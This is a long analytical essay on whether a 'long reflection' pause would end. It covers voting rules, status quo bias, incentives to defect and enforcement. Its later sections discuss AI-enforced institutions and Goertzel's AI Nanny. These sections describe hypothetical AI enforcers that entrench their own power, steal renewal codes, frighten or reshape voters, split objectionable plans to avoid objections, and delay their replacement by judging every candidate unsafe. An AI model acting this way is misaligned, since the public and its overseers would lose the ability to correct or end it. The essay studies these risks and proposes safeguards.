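The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for those who must agree before a policy can change. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their views move further apart, but adding one whose views lie between those of the others makes no difference. Twenty governments that thought alike would behave more like one, and their chance of agreeing would be closer to 95 percent. The cultural diversity that MacAskill wants would make the lower figure more realistic.

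After a failed vote, though, the twenty governments could vote again. If they voted once a century with the same odds each time, the pause would have only about a 1 percent chance of surviving ten votes. For the pause to become permanent, some government would have to refuse every time, or agreement would have to become less likely over time. If each government had a 1 percent chance of being one that would always refuse, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one of them was.

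Hanson's point about attitudes gives a reason for agreement to become less likely over time, and how fast people get used to the pause matters at least as much as whether they do. Suppose the chance of a successful vote starts at 36 percent and halves with each century's vote as people get used to the pause. The pause then has about a 44 percent chance of never ending. If it does end, there is more than a 90 percent chance that it ends within the first three votes. But if the chance of a successful vote falls more slowly, to a half of its starting value, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the pause will end eventually, although it still has about a 14 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

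Even without vetoes, the default can decide the result. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want to end the pause. The pause continues if ending it requires a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes, but the same voters, with the same opinions, would let it lapse if extending it required that majority instead.

One reason to make ending the pause harder than continuing it is that people can correct an unnecessary extension at the next vote, but they can't call back a probe they have launched. This is a good reason for one extension, but it is much less convincing for the hundredth.

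The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that supermajority rules protect only minorities that like the status quo. A minority that the status quo harms needs more allies to change it than it would under simple majority rule. He thinks simple majority rule protects minorities better, because the losers of one vote can form a new coalition and win the next. His argument applies well to votes on renewing the pause but badly to a vote on launching probes, since the losers of that vote might never get another chance.

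### Who gains from delay

Governments and groups that are doing well under the pause have a reason to vote to extend it, as do the people it employs. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* suggests that the pause would be wonderful for philosophers with time to think and read, but that many others would have to give up gains from new technology. MacAskill conceded to Wiblin that a moral philosopher who calls moral philosophy incredibly important may sound self-serving. After a few centuries, the universities, courts and inspectorates that ran the reflection would have budgets and staff who sincerely believed in their work.

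Delay also strengthens the bargaining position of anyone who doesn't mind waiting. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a prize that loses value while they argue. If the offers follow each other quickly, the parties share the prize in inverse proportion to their impatience. So if one camp loses 1 percent of the value of a settlement with a year's delay and the other loses 4 percent, the patient camp gets about four fifths, regardless of its size or the quality of its arguments.

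The impatient camp might include people who want a forbidden treatment for ageing while they are still alive to use it, or who want to live in a radically different kind of body. A year's delay matters little to total utilitarians, so they would seem to be in a strong bargaining position. But they have the most to lose from a permanent pause, so they might concede a great deal if they thought one was likely.

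MacAskill suggests limiting national populations so that no one culture becomes powerful enough to conquer the rest, but these limits might also protect those that are already dominant. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, rejects his comparison with competition law because that law forbids only certain unfair ways of getting or using a monopoly. A firm may still dominate its market by making better products. A similar law for countries would stop them from growing through slavery but let them grow through births and immigration.

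Larks also thinks the United States and close allies such as Britain and Canada could conceivably conquer the world today. If the reflection began tomorrow, the United States might therefore have to halt immigration immediately and perhaps deport people. If a population grew through births, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a limit on its size without atrocities.

These are serious problems with the limits, but the limits would not necessarily freeze the ranking of countries. A cap on the largest countries would leave the smaller ones free to catch up. The ban on settling other stars is more likely to preserve the ranking, because it would stop anyone from getting ahead by finding new territory. It would also stop people from fleeing the solar system during the pause. Larks points out that people's ability to flee to the hills has historically limited how badly empires could treat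 them.

MacAskill can reply that the powerful would gain even more without a pause. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, quotes MacAskill's argument that ruling out lock-in for everyone would "remove the pressure to get there first". A country with 1 percent of the world's resources might still have 1 percent after a long pause, but it would probably get nothing in a race for the galaxy. It could reasonably vote for the pause even though the pause also suited its stronger neighbours.

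The reply assumes that something changes before the pause ends. If the strongest country is still the strongest then, it can launch first, and the pause will only have delayed the weaker countries' defeat. Those countries would do better if they used the time to catch up, or if all countries agreed in advance how to divide what lies outside the solar system. Otherwise, they would have their own reason to keep voting to extend the pause.

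### The pull of what already exists

People with nothing to gain from the pause might still vote to keep it because it is already in place. Psychologists and economists use the term "status quo bias" for an undue preference for the existing state of affairs. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) tested for it in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* by giving 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, the student inherits money and has to choose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Some students read a neutral version in which none of the money was invested yet. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four investments, which varied between students, and that switching would cost almost nothing. No student saw two versions of the same question.

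Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that students chose an option more often when it was already in place. If 50 percent chose an option in the neutral version, where nothing was in place, about 59 percent would choose it when it was the status quo and about 41 percent when something else was. If four options were equally popular in the neutral version, the one in place would get 38.5 percent and each of the others 20.5. The difference between how often students chose an option when it was in place and when it wasn't was statistically significant in only 31 of 54 cases, even at the lenient 10 percent level.

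They also found that the bias was stronger when there were more options and weaker when people had a clear favourite. The bias towards continuing the pause would therefore likely be strong if a long reflection failed to reach an answer, because its members would have to choose among many unfamiliar futures, with the pause as the one option they knew. If their views had converged, the bias would probably matter much less.

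In the students' answers, an alternative to the status quo typically got about 83 percent of the support it had in the neutral version. Nobody knows whether a vote on the pause would show a similar bias, but the table uses the 83 percent figure to illustrate how such a bias would interact with a voting rule. It shows what share of people would have to favour ending the pause in a neutral setting for the vote to end it.

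| Voting rule | Without status quo bias | With the bias found in the students |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority to end the pause | Just over 50 percent | About 60 percent |
| Two thirds to end it | 67 percent | 80 percent |
| Nine tenths to end it | 90 percent | Impossible |
| Two thirds to continue it | Just over 33 percent | Just over 40 percent |

The "impossible" entry extrapolates the formula beyond the range where it can be trusted, so the other rows are more informative. Requiring a supermajority to end the pause adds to the existing bias toward continuing it, while requiring one to continue the pause counteracts that bias.

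People also favor the status quo in real decisions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser compared Harvard employees' health insurance plans in 1986. Among employees aged 52 to 61, half of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-established Blue Cross plan, but only about a quarter of new enrollees chose it. About 3 percent of employees switched plans in a typical year. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Customers were offered six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they already had, as did 58.3 percent of those with unreliable service. Fewer than 6 percent of either group chose the other's service.

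Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions in two preregistered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants. They found strong support for the bias in the questions about a budget, an investment and a job, but not in the one about the colour of a car. They also describe a study of car insurance in which the law set the default. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75 percent kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the full right, and 20 percent bought it.

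*Loss Aversion and Status-Quo Label Bias* (Bar-Hillel, 2004) summarizes the usual explanation, which is that people judge options by comparison with what they have and mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. A generation that ended the pause would give up a world it knew, and most of the gains would go to people who didn't exist yet, so the losses might weigh more.

Xiao and colleagues note that keeping the status quo can make sense when switching takes a lot of effort or resources, or when people know too little about the alternatives. Both would be true at the end of a long reflection. But they also review evidence that people tend to assume that existing things are good, and that long-standing things are good. The second tendency would be particularly important here, since it would make the pause more popular simply because it was getting older, and Hanson's argument depends on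 an effect like this.

None of this research covers more than a few years of anyone's life, and most of the experimental questions were hypothetical. People would presumably think harder about the future of humanity than about an imaginary portfolio. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser expect the bias to be stronger outside the laboratory, because people there have lived with their earlier choices, have defended them to others, and may not notice that there is a decision to make.

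The Harvard figures give some grounds for hope that new generations would judge the pause afresh. Most of the shift to newer plans came from new employees, who weren't attached to the old plan, rather than from existing members who switched. But the new employees came from outside Harvard and had to pick a plan. Children born during the pause would have lived under it all their lives and might never have to choose whether to continue it.

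### Whether people would choose the pause afresh

Ord and Bostrom devised a test for this bias fourteen years before Ord published *The Precipice*. It applies to anyone who thinks that either increasing or reducing some quantity would make things worse. Bostrom and Ord argue that such a person is probably biased towards the status quo unless they can explain why the present level happens to be the best. They reason that most quantities could take a wide range of values, and few of those values are better than all the higher and lower ones.

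They applied this "reversal test" to human intelligence and concluded that the case for genetic enhancement is much stronger than people commonly realize. That conclusion is compatible with Ord's later call for reflection before any such step, since the paper assumes a medically safe technique and leaves open whether there are moral objections unrelated to consequences. But a critic of the long reflection could fairly ask whether a ban on enhancement would pass the test.

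The reversal test can be applied to the pause as a whole. A society 2,000 years into the pause might forbid travel to other stars, allow settlements on Mars, and refuse to relax the ban. If it would also refuse to extend the ban to Mars, it needs to explain why the present restrictions are the right ones. It could cite the disruption that any change would cause, but disruption is temporary and the gains might be permanent. It could cite risk, but Bostrom and Ord accept this answer only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains.

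The society has a better answer in option value, which explains why it might reject a small relaxation of the pause without wanting a stricter ban. But people could give that answer in any century, so the test would be more useful if they had to say what they still expected to learn.

In a harder version of the test, a poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone slightly less intelligent, so people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the effect. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and they will become more intelligent than before unless they do something. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. If so, the treatment would also have been worth taking without the poison.

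The second half of that story can be adapted to the pause. Suppose nobody has ever banned interstellar travel, but a cloud of dust around the solar system has destroyed every probe for 2,000 years. The dust is now clearing. Would people build a barrier to replace it? If they would, they have reasons for the pause besides habit. If they wouldn't, but a similar society with a ban would keep it, the second society is probably attached to the ban because it already exists.

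Ord and MacAskill would presumably want the barrier in the first year, when almost everything remained to be learned. Status quo bias can't explain their support for a pause, because no pause exists today. In the pause's 2,000th year, after ten centuries without an important new argument, the case for building a barrier would be much weaker, and people's reluctance to lift a ban would look more like habit.

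Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and ending the pause would be one of the largest in history. They also distinguish a mistake in judgement from a real attachment. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them swap. About 90 percent kept what they had, but they may simply have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be irrational.

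Hanson mostly predicts that people would grow attached to a static world. Those who sincerely valued such a world could consider the dust cloud, say they would build the barrier, and make no error by their own standards. The reversal test can correct biased judgements about consequences, but people can't use it to discover that they have come to value the wrong things. They would need the moral arguments that the long reflection is supposed to produce to discover that.

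### Restless generations

The opposite prediction is that later generations would grow impatient. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* asks why 500 generations should give up their own interests for people more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Its author thinks a pause might last only if people lived long enough for most of them to see it end. Otherwise it would be a brief reflection before everyone did what they had planned anyway. He also suspects that nobody would want to stop reflecting. Both reactions could occur in different people, since philosophers might love the pause while would-be settlers hated it.

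The historical evidence is ambiguous about whether people would tolerate a long pause. For most of the human past, technology changed so slowly that people lived much as their distant ancestors had, so humans can evidently tolerate a static world. But people in the Stone Age weren't holding back from technology they knew how to build. People in a long reflection would know what they were missing, and they would spend their lives debating whether to have it.

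How much people resented the ban would probably depend on what it covered. Interstellar settlement would be expensive and would do little for most people alive at the time, so a ban on it might cause few complaints. But a ban on treatments that could let people live past 120 would harm nearly everyone. Each new generation would discover this as it aged, and people would be unlikely to get so used to the ban that they stopped minding their own deaths.

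Schliesser gives a moral reason to expect resistance. He draws on the political philosopher Chandran Kukathas, who thinks nothing worse can happen to a person than being unable to avoid acting against conscience. Schliesser claims only that this is very bad, but he says it leads to indignation and then political resistance. He grants that MacAskill means well, but objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. People born into a long reflection couldn't have consented to it either.

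Kukathas's distinction between being forced into a life one finds repugnant and being unable to live the life one would choose weakens this objection to the pause. A ban on launching probes mostly stops people from living as they would choose. It doesn't make would-be settlers take part in anything they think is wrong, unless they believe, as some might, that it is wrong to leave the galaxy empty or to let people die when a forbidden treatment could save them. People who came to regard settlement as an atrocity would also be acting on conscience when they resisted an attempt to end the pause.

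Impatience is probably most likely to end the pause in its early years, when people still remember life without the ban and can name the projects they had to abandon. If the pause outlasted those people, it might become harder to end. This would fit the example in which the chance of a successful vote to end the pause halves every century, so a pause that survives the first few votes will probably last. But a growing population, a new treatment or a long run of fruitless debate could make each generation more impatient than the last.

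Widespread impatience might not be enough to end the pause legally. If 70 percent of people were tired of the ban and 30 percent loved it, the majority could end it under a two-thirds rule but not under a three-quarters rule. Under the three-quarters rule, the majority might keep losing votes for centuries, until some of its members left without permission.

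## Who enforces the pause, and whether they can be made to stop

A group that left for another star without permission could end the pause for everyone, and it might gain a great deal by going first. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker argues that the pause would therefore collapse before it was complete.

### Why the pause might break

A group has a selfish reason to explore the galaxy if it would gain more from being first than from the better choices that waiting might bring. Other groups can work this out too, and the likelier it seems that somebody will go, the less anyone can hope to gain by waiting and the stronger everyone's reason to go first. Stocker concludes that if people widely understood this, they would all know that the reflection had no chance of finishing. He compares them to the Allies in the Second World War, who may have been rational to develop nuclear weapons,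 despite the danger to humanity, to deny them to the Axis powers. Fear of a rival was enough to make the Allies build the bomb, even though Germany never came close to building one.

The temptation to launch early could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole galaxy, settled without reflection, is worth 1, and that reflection would double its value. If 20 groups share it equally at the end, waiting is worth 0.1 to each. A group that launches early and takes half the galaxy gets 0.5. Waiting is then the better choice only if the chance of being stopped and left with nothing is above 80 percent. If the group also saw an even chance that a rival would go first and take everything, waiting would be worth only 0.05, and the chance of being stopped would have to be above 90 percent.

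Stocker goes too far in saying that the reflection would have no chance. A group that cares how good the future is, regardless of who owns it, has much less to gain by going first. But one group is enough to break the pause, so whether it holds depends on how the most selfish or impatient group would behave, not the average one. The gain from going first also depends on whether the first settlers could keep what they took. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that star systems might be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first arrivals could hold them indefinitely. If they are not easier to defend, a larger fleet could take them later.

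Even rare attempts to leave would be a serious problem over a long enough period. If somebody tried once a decade for 10,000 years, the enforcers would have to keep each attempt's chance of success to about one in 9,500 to have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all.

The best counterargument Stocker can think of is that the reflection might be very short. All the people who have ever lived have together performed roughly 10³⁶ mental computations, and a computer the size of a planet could in principle perform a million times as many every second. If the right AI system could answer the moral questions in a few days, nobody would have much time to defect. But people would first have to build the computer, and they could race one another or make disastrous choices while building it.

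### Two opposite failures

Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that preventing irreversible change for centuries would require global coordination so intrusive that it would deserve the name "world government". Stocker partly anticipates this argument, saying that only authoritarian institutions could stop people from breaking the pause out of self-interest.

The two critics nevertheless predict opposite failures. Stocker expects the pause to end too soon, while Hanson fears it might never end. Either could be right, depending on how strong the enforcement is. The table shows an invented example of a pause planned to last 1,000 years. In each century there is some chance that a group breaks the ban, and some chance that the enforcers escape everyone's control and make the pause permanent.

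| Enforcement | Chance of a break per century | Chance per century that enforcers escape control | Ends as planned | Breaks early | Becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 percent | 0.1 percent | 11 percent | 89 percent | Under 1 percent |
| Moderate | 2 percent | 2 percent | 66 percent | 17 percent | 17 percent |
| Strong | 0.1 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent | Under 1 percent | 89 percent |
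| Strong but accountable | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 98 percent | 1 percent | 1 percent |

If stronger enforcers are always harder to control, reducing one kind of failure increases the other, and a moderate level of enforcement does best. The last row assumes that the enforcers can stop any launch but will obey a lawful order to end the pause. This is plausible, because many countries have armies that could overthrow the government and don't. But no country has kept its army under civilian control for 1,000 years.

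### Testing the bare minimum

Ord's idea is to protect humanity from catastrophe with the bare minimum of binding international constraints and no world state. The same approach might work for the long reflection, since a ban on interstellar launches forbids very little and most people would never want to break it.

However, the inspectors would have to notice quite small projects. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy beyond it. An hour of that output, divided among the Milky Way's 100 billion or more stars, is at most about eight days of the world's present energy use per star. A society able to settle the galaxy would probably have far more energy than ours, so it might not notice the loss. One successful launch might be enough, because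 MacAskill imagines that each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots able to build a new industrial base.

The constraints could therefore forbid as little as possible and still require inspectors to search every place where somebody could hide a launch, including any bases on other planets. A ban on genetic enhancement would interfere more with family life, but inspectors could miss a few secret clinics without the change becoming irreversible for humanity as a whole. So the bare minimum is less realistic for interstellar settlement, which MacAskill wants people to put off, than for genetic enhancement, which is one of Ord's examples.

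A defender of the pause can reply that humanity would need most of this surveillance anyway. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that any civilization that wanted to survive might need extensive surveillance to prevent worldwide destruction. A civilization that had already achieved existential security would presumably have inspectors who could find a hidden weapons laboratory, and they could look for hidden spacecraft too. This is a good reply to the charge that the pause would need a huge new apparatus, but it also means that a very powerful one would exist before the reflection began.

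### Locking in openness

To keep the future open, people may have to make some institutions very hard to change. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. Ord also wrote in an endnote that one might conclude humanity should lock in only the minimization of lock-in, though he prefers softer measures such as supermajority rules.

Schliesser quotes a passage in which MacAskill compares narrow-minded values with open-minded and morally exploratory ones. "If lock-in is going to occur either way," MacAskill writes, people should push towards the exploratory values. The argument depends on that condition, because if lock-in would not otherwise occur, a permanent guardian of openness could cause the lock-in he worries about.

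In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson distinguishes two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world and suppress every deviation. Or, in a stable universe, competition might gradually make the fittest values the most common. A pause could hold back this competition, but only by creating a power that might itself take over.

To reduce the danger, Finnveden and colleagues suggest it might be good to have an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. An enforced long reflection would need roughly this kind of institution. But they add that building it might require some of the same methods that could lock in much more specific values, so a great deal would depend on how the founders wrote the exceptions. For example, if a constitution allowed change by democratic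 vote but didn't mention digital minds, whoever interpreted it would decide whether digital minds could vote, and so might decide the result.

### How AI could uphold a rule indefinitely

Human enforcers change their minds, take bribes and eventually die. An AGI-based institution, in which AI systems of at least human ability uphold the rules, might avoid these problems. In his essay, MacAskill summarizes how a dominant country or a world government could use such an institution to enforce a constitution forever.

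Its builders would begin by training an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. A stored mind can preserve far more of what the founders meant than a written text can. Finnveden and colleagues note that nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would think about a moral dilemma created by new technology. The founders could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the AI, which could then judge cases they had not foreseen.

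The builders would then give the AI the power to enforce the constitution. The AI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution and consult the AI about disputed meanings. The robots would also stop anyone from building robots that were not loyal to the constitution. Since machines could do every essential job, nobody could bring down the institution by going on strike or refusing to fire on a crowd.

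Finnveden and colleagues calculate that such an institution could afford an AI to watch each person. In 2022, eight chips that together could do roughly as much computation as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after 20 years.

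They doubt the institution would need to go so far. It would have to stop anyone else from gaining enough military power to threaten it, and stop people from escaping its control and building a rival civilization elsewhere. It might also have to suppress certain ideas, though they think this is less likely. Preventing escape means banning unauthorized space travel, and the long reflection would also ban travel to other stars. An enforcer designed to stay in power would therefore have its own reason to keep the ban, whatever people had learned in the meantime. It might lose that reason only once it controlled all the territory anyone could reach.

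The builders would also store copies of the AI in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Copies also protect against small errors. If each copy of a piece of information independently has a 1 percent chance of being corrupted, the chance that most copies are wrong is about one in 3,400 with three copies, one in 100,000 with five and one in 3 million with seven. But copying can't correct a mistake in the original.

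Finally, the institution would use the stored original to check its successors, because AI systems that work in the world have to learn, and their goals might shift as they do. It could reload the original, explain the situation and ask whether the newer systems were still faithful. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. The order in which a copy hears the arguments might affect its answer, so Finnveden and colleagues would inform several copies in different ways and let them discuss the case.

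### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible but say much less about whether anyone would build it. They are confident in two parts of their argument, that digital storage can preserve a set of values and that an institution with uncontested military and economic power could stop others from overthrowing it. Their main doubt about this kind of control is cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage if power were highly centralized.

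They are less certain that people could align an AI with the constitution and keep it aligned as it learned, a problem nobody had solved when they wrote. But they think an institution without rivals would face an easier version of it, since AI of roughly human ability would be enough and the builders could use slow, expensive methods. They are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely.

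MacAskill thinks people could do something similar without a world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to uphold it, as long as each could verify what the other's systems would do. This would answer Stocker, because each country could safely wait if it knew the other's forces would refuse to help break the treaty. It would also partly answer Hanson, since a treaty can cover a single subject. But every country capable of a launch would have to join, and none could change its mind later unless the treaty allowed it.

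### A pause with no way out

The long reflection is meant to protect inquiry that changes people's minds, but an enforcer that has to guard against changes in its own values could prevent that inquiry. Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could keep its AI systems away from troubling arguments. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical progress by stopping all reasoning that might plausibly change its values. They hope that few institutions would do this.

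Checking against the original AI could cause a subtler version of the same problem. Suppose ancient Athens had stored a copy of Aristotle's mind to check whether later judges were still faithful to its laws. If the judges had abolished slavery, the copy might have concluded that something had corrupted them, however good their reasons. An AI from the first year of the pause might react the same way to people's moral views in its five-thousandth year.

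Suppose the founders' constitution says that nobody may launch a probe until humanity is sufficiently confident about its aims, and that the AI decides when that condition is met. After 3,000 years, 90 percent of people say they are ready. The AI compares their reasons with what the founders meant by confidence and rules that they aren't ready. It might be right, but if it is wrong, people have nowhere to appeal. If they campaign for a different judge, the AI might treat the campaign as an attempt to get around the constitution. Nobody could then end the pause, even though it is formally reversible and the AI is working as the founders designed it.

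Finnveden and colleagues say that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. But in a footnote they consider an institution that values keeping power, obeying the population and not interfering with people's beliefs. If the population comes to want a different system, the institution has to give up one of the three. A founder who wanted the pause to be reversible would have to state in advance that keeping power ranks below the other two.

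Even this might not be enough if the enforcer could influence what voters want. MacAskill expects that most new beings after AGI will be AI systems whose designers choose their preferences, and that parents will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship might then need no surveillance, because its citizens would all support it. Similarly, an enforcer that controlled the design of new citizens could hold a free vote on the pause every year without risk of losing.

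An AI reliable enough to enforce a permanent pause could also make a temporary one more credible, because a well-aligned AI might keep a promise to stop that a human government would break. Finnveden and colleagues claim that an AGI-based institution could pursue its values until something outside it intervened or "until the values in question imply that they should stop". When they argue that nobody could overthrow it, they assume that it tries to keep power for as long as possible. Its founders could instead leave out that aim and give it an end date, which needs far less interpretation than a phrase like "sufficiently confident".

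### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an enforcer with an end date of this kind. He wanted to delay the Singularity, a period of radical technological change driven by AI far more capable than people, until humanity knew how to make it go well. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI with worldwide surveillance, a huge force of robots, and intelligence perhaps as far above ours as ours is above that of apes. It would stop people from developing dangerous technology, help to abolish disease and involuntary death, and then step aside, as a nanny does when the children grow up.

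His reasons resemble Stocker's. He thinks that China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States stopped developing a powerful technology, and that individuals will be able to do more and more damage with fewer resources. He grants that the plan would "sort of" require a world government. Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do today, or some group would have to install the nanny without asking everyone else's permission.

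The nanny would have to hand the world over to an AI more intelligent than itself "within 200 years". People would then get control back only if that AI gave it to them. Goertzel calls the figure somewhat arbitrary, and he isn't consistent about what it means. "Within" allows the nanny to leave early, but when he imagines someone solving the problem after 20 years, he says people would have to wait another 180, and recommends patience.

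The 200-year limit could also be extended. Goertzel says that if nobody had solved the problem by then, people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for handing over. If someone discovered a fatal flaw soon after the launch and nobody could undo the mistake, his only answer is "Oops." He regards a permanent or very long ban on new technology as undesirable. Yet *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) considers designs that would forestall the Singularity "eternally" as well as designs that would only delay it. The two kinds would have nearly the same powers and differ mainly in their instructions.

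Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, shared Goertzel's proposal on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. A commenter, jimrandomh, saw some merit in it but pointed out that the handover might conflict with the nanny's other duties, since a more intelligent AI would itself be a threatening technology and somebody would have to research and test it before the handover. Carl Shulman replied that Goertzel probably meant to stop only unauthorized research. This removes the conflict, but the nanny would presumably do the authorizing, and it could then delay its own replacement by finding every candidate unsafe.

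The same commenter doubted one of Goertzel's main safeguards, a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Whether people object to a plan often depends on how somebody describes it, and the nanny could divide an objectionable plan into harmless-looking parts. People might also come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. The safeguard might also fail to end a pause, because it restricts what the nanny does, and continuing the pause might not count as doing anything.

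Goertzel also wanted the nanny to listen when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals. This would help if the nanny had misunderstood the exit condition. But jimrandomh called it a security hole, because a system that accepts good corrections may accept bad ones. A group that wanted to launch early would have reason to persuade the nanny that the founders had meant something else.

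A broader objection is that nobody could build a safe nanny without solving most of the problem it was meant to give humanity time to solve. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a nanny would take most, if not all, of the work needed for a friendly AI, meaning one that reliably respects human values. Goertzel found a similar claim implausible, because the nanny wouldn't have to keep its goals while redesigning itself to become vastly more intelligent. Finnveden and colleagues give him some support by describing an easier alignment problem, but they assume AI of about human ability, which supervisors of similar ability could test. If the nanny were as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes, people would have little hope of checking it, so a pause enforcer would be safer if it were no more intelligent than the job required.

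### What a dependable handover would need

Someone other than the enforcer should decide when the pause is over. This could be a court or an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, with its own investigators so that it didn't depend on the enforcer for its facts. If the enforcer is an AI, it should be told to stop when the assembly votes to stop, because then it only has to check that the vote was genuine. An AI told to stop when humanity is ready would have to judge that for itself, and might overrule the assembly. Would-be settlers might try to bribe or threaten the assembly, but requiring two votes several years apart would make this harder.

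The enforcer's authority should also lapse unless people renew it. An expiry clause in the ban would achieve little if the robots kept obeying the AI afterwards. The robots could be designed to shut down unless an office run by people sent them new codes every few years. If the AI's goal were to uphold the pause no matter what, it would have a reason to steal the codes or frighten voters into renewing them. Its goal should be to uphold the pause only while its authorization lasts, and it should have no instructions to seek renewal. Otherwise it might use each term to make the next one more secure, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" when it leads to permanent power.

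Rules that lapse by default make people decide whether to renew them, but people may renew them every time. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Althaus's post, gave the example of Britain's income tax, which began as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it each time.

People would also have to be able to govern without the enforcer. If AI systems ran the courts, the police and the power stations for 1,000 years, nobody alive at the end would have done any of these jobs, and voters might sensibly refuse to end the pause. To prevent this, people would have to keep doing some of the work throughout, even if they did it worse than the AI. They could also rehearse the handover by running one region at a time without the AI for a few years. The ban on interstellar launches would stay in force everywhere during these rehearsals, which would limit the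 harm from a failure.

The handover would be easier if the system that enforced the pause were separate from the one that protected people from engineered plagues and other catastrophes. A single system for both would be cheaper, and Finnveden and colleagues note that once a society has paid the fixed costs of stability, more of it may cost little. But if ending the pause meant losing protection from plagues, voters would have a strong reason to continue the pause, even if they had learned everything they wanted to know. With separate systems, they could end the pause by dismissing the guards at the launch sites, and still be protected from plagues by the guards at the laboratories.

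## How temporary pauses become long ones

A pause can become permanent even if nobody wanted that at the start. People can agree to a short pause, then keep extending it for good reasons until it has lasted far longer than anyone would originally have accepted. MacAskill has described this process as both a danger and a hope.

### The danger and the hope

In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls this danger "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years very likely, then use those 20 to prepare for 40 more. They don't need to start with a plan to rule forever or the means to do it. Their control can also widen, if they first secure only their own positions and later fix particular laws. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone could hold power indefinitely.

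MacAskill thinks most rulers would have reasons to stay in power. Whatever they value, they can protect it better with power than without it, and other people want to take that power away. A well-meaning ruler might even think it reckless to step down, since a fascist regime could take over later. Some of the tools for staying in power would also be easy to justify. Surveillance that keeps a government in power for a few years may also help it catch people making biological weapons.

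MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, hopes that people could reach a society on track for a near-best future by starting with short pauses and extending them. Suppose the country that leads in AI pauses its most advanced development for a month. By the end of the month, its leaders may decide that they need another, and then several more. Or suppose that once people have built human-level AI that reliably does what they intend, the leading country invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution. They would have to settle what rights AI systems have and who gets the resources in space. If a month turned out to be too short, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate. The whole process might take months, or it might take thousands of years if people insisted on doing the thinking themselves and would not defer to AI advisers.

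A one-month pause is much easier to get than a pause of decades, and MacAskill thinks the leading country could manage it alone without losing its lead. If the pause could be extended, nobody would have to guess today how long the reflection should be, and the people deciding on each extension would know more than we do and have better advice. But repeated extensions could also add up to a reflection of thousands of years without anyone ever agreeing to one that long.

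OscarD, a commenter on the post, expects people who favour rapid AI development to see a slippery slope. If supporters of a short pause say openly that it may grow into a long one, they may find it harder to win a majority for even the first month. OscarD doesn't think they should hide the idea. The problem is not only one of presentation, though.

Opponents who expect a one-month pause to last ten years have as much reason to fight it as they would have to fight a ten-year pause. Supporters could reassure them by setting a date by which the pause must end, but then they couldn't extend it if they needed more time.

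### What separates a good extension from a bad one

Jacob Watts, another commenter, points out that the rulers in the first story want the same thing throughout, and that power helps them get more power. In a pause for reflection, people's aims are supposed to change, so it is less clear why one extension should lead to a longer one. Watts thinks the explanation is that more deliberation really is a good idea, and that deliberating makes people better at seeing this. MacAskill similarly suggests that decision-makers who reflected a little might realize they should reflect much more.

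After a month of reflection, people might think they need another, but they might also find that they have learned enough. If they treat every possible result as a reason to continue, their decision doesn't depend on what they learn. Good motives are not much protection against this, since MacAskill's well-meaning ruler extends his rule out of conscience.

Watts also objects that the constitutional convention is an example of gradual lock-in, because the delegates bind the world first for a month and then for a year. This objection seems right, if incomplete. People would start relying on a one-year constitution as soon as it took effect, and those who did well under it would enter the next round of talks with more to defend.

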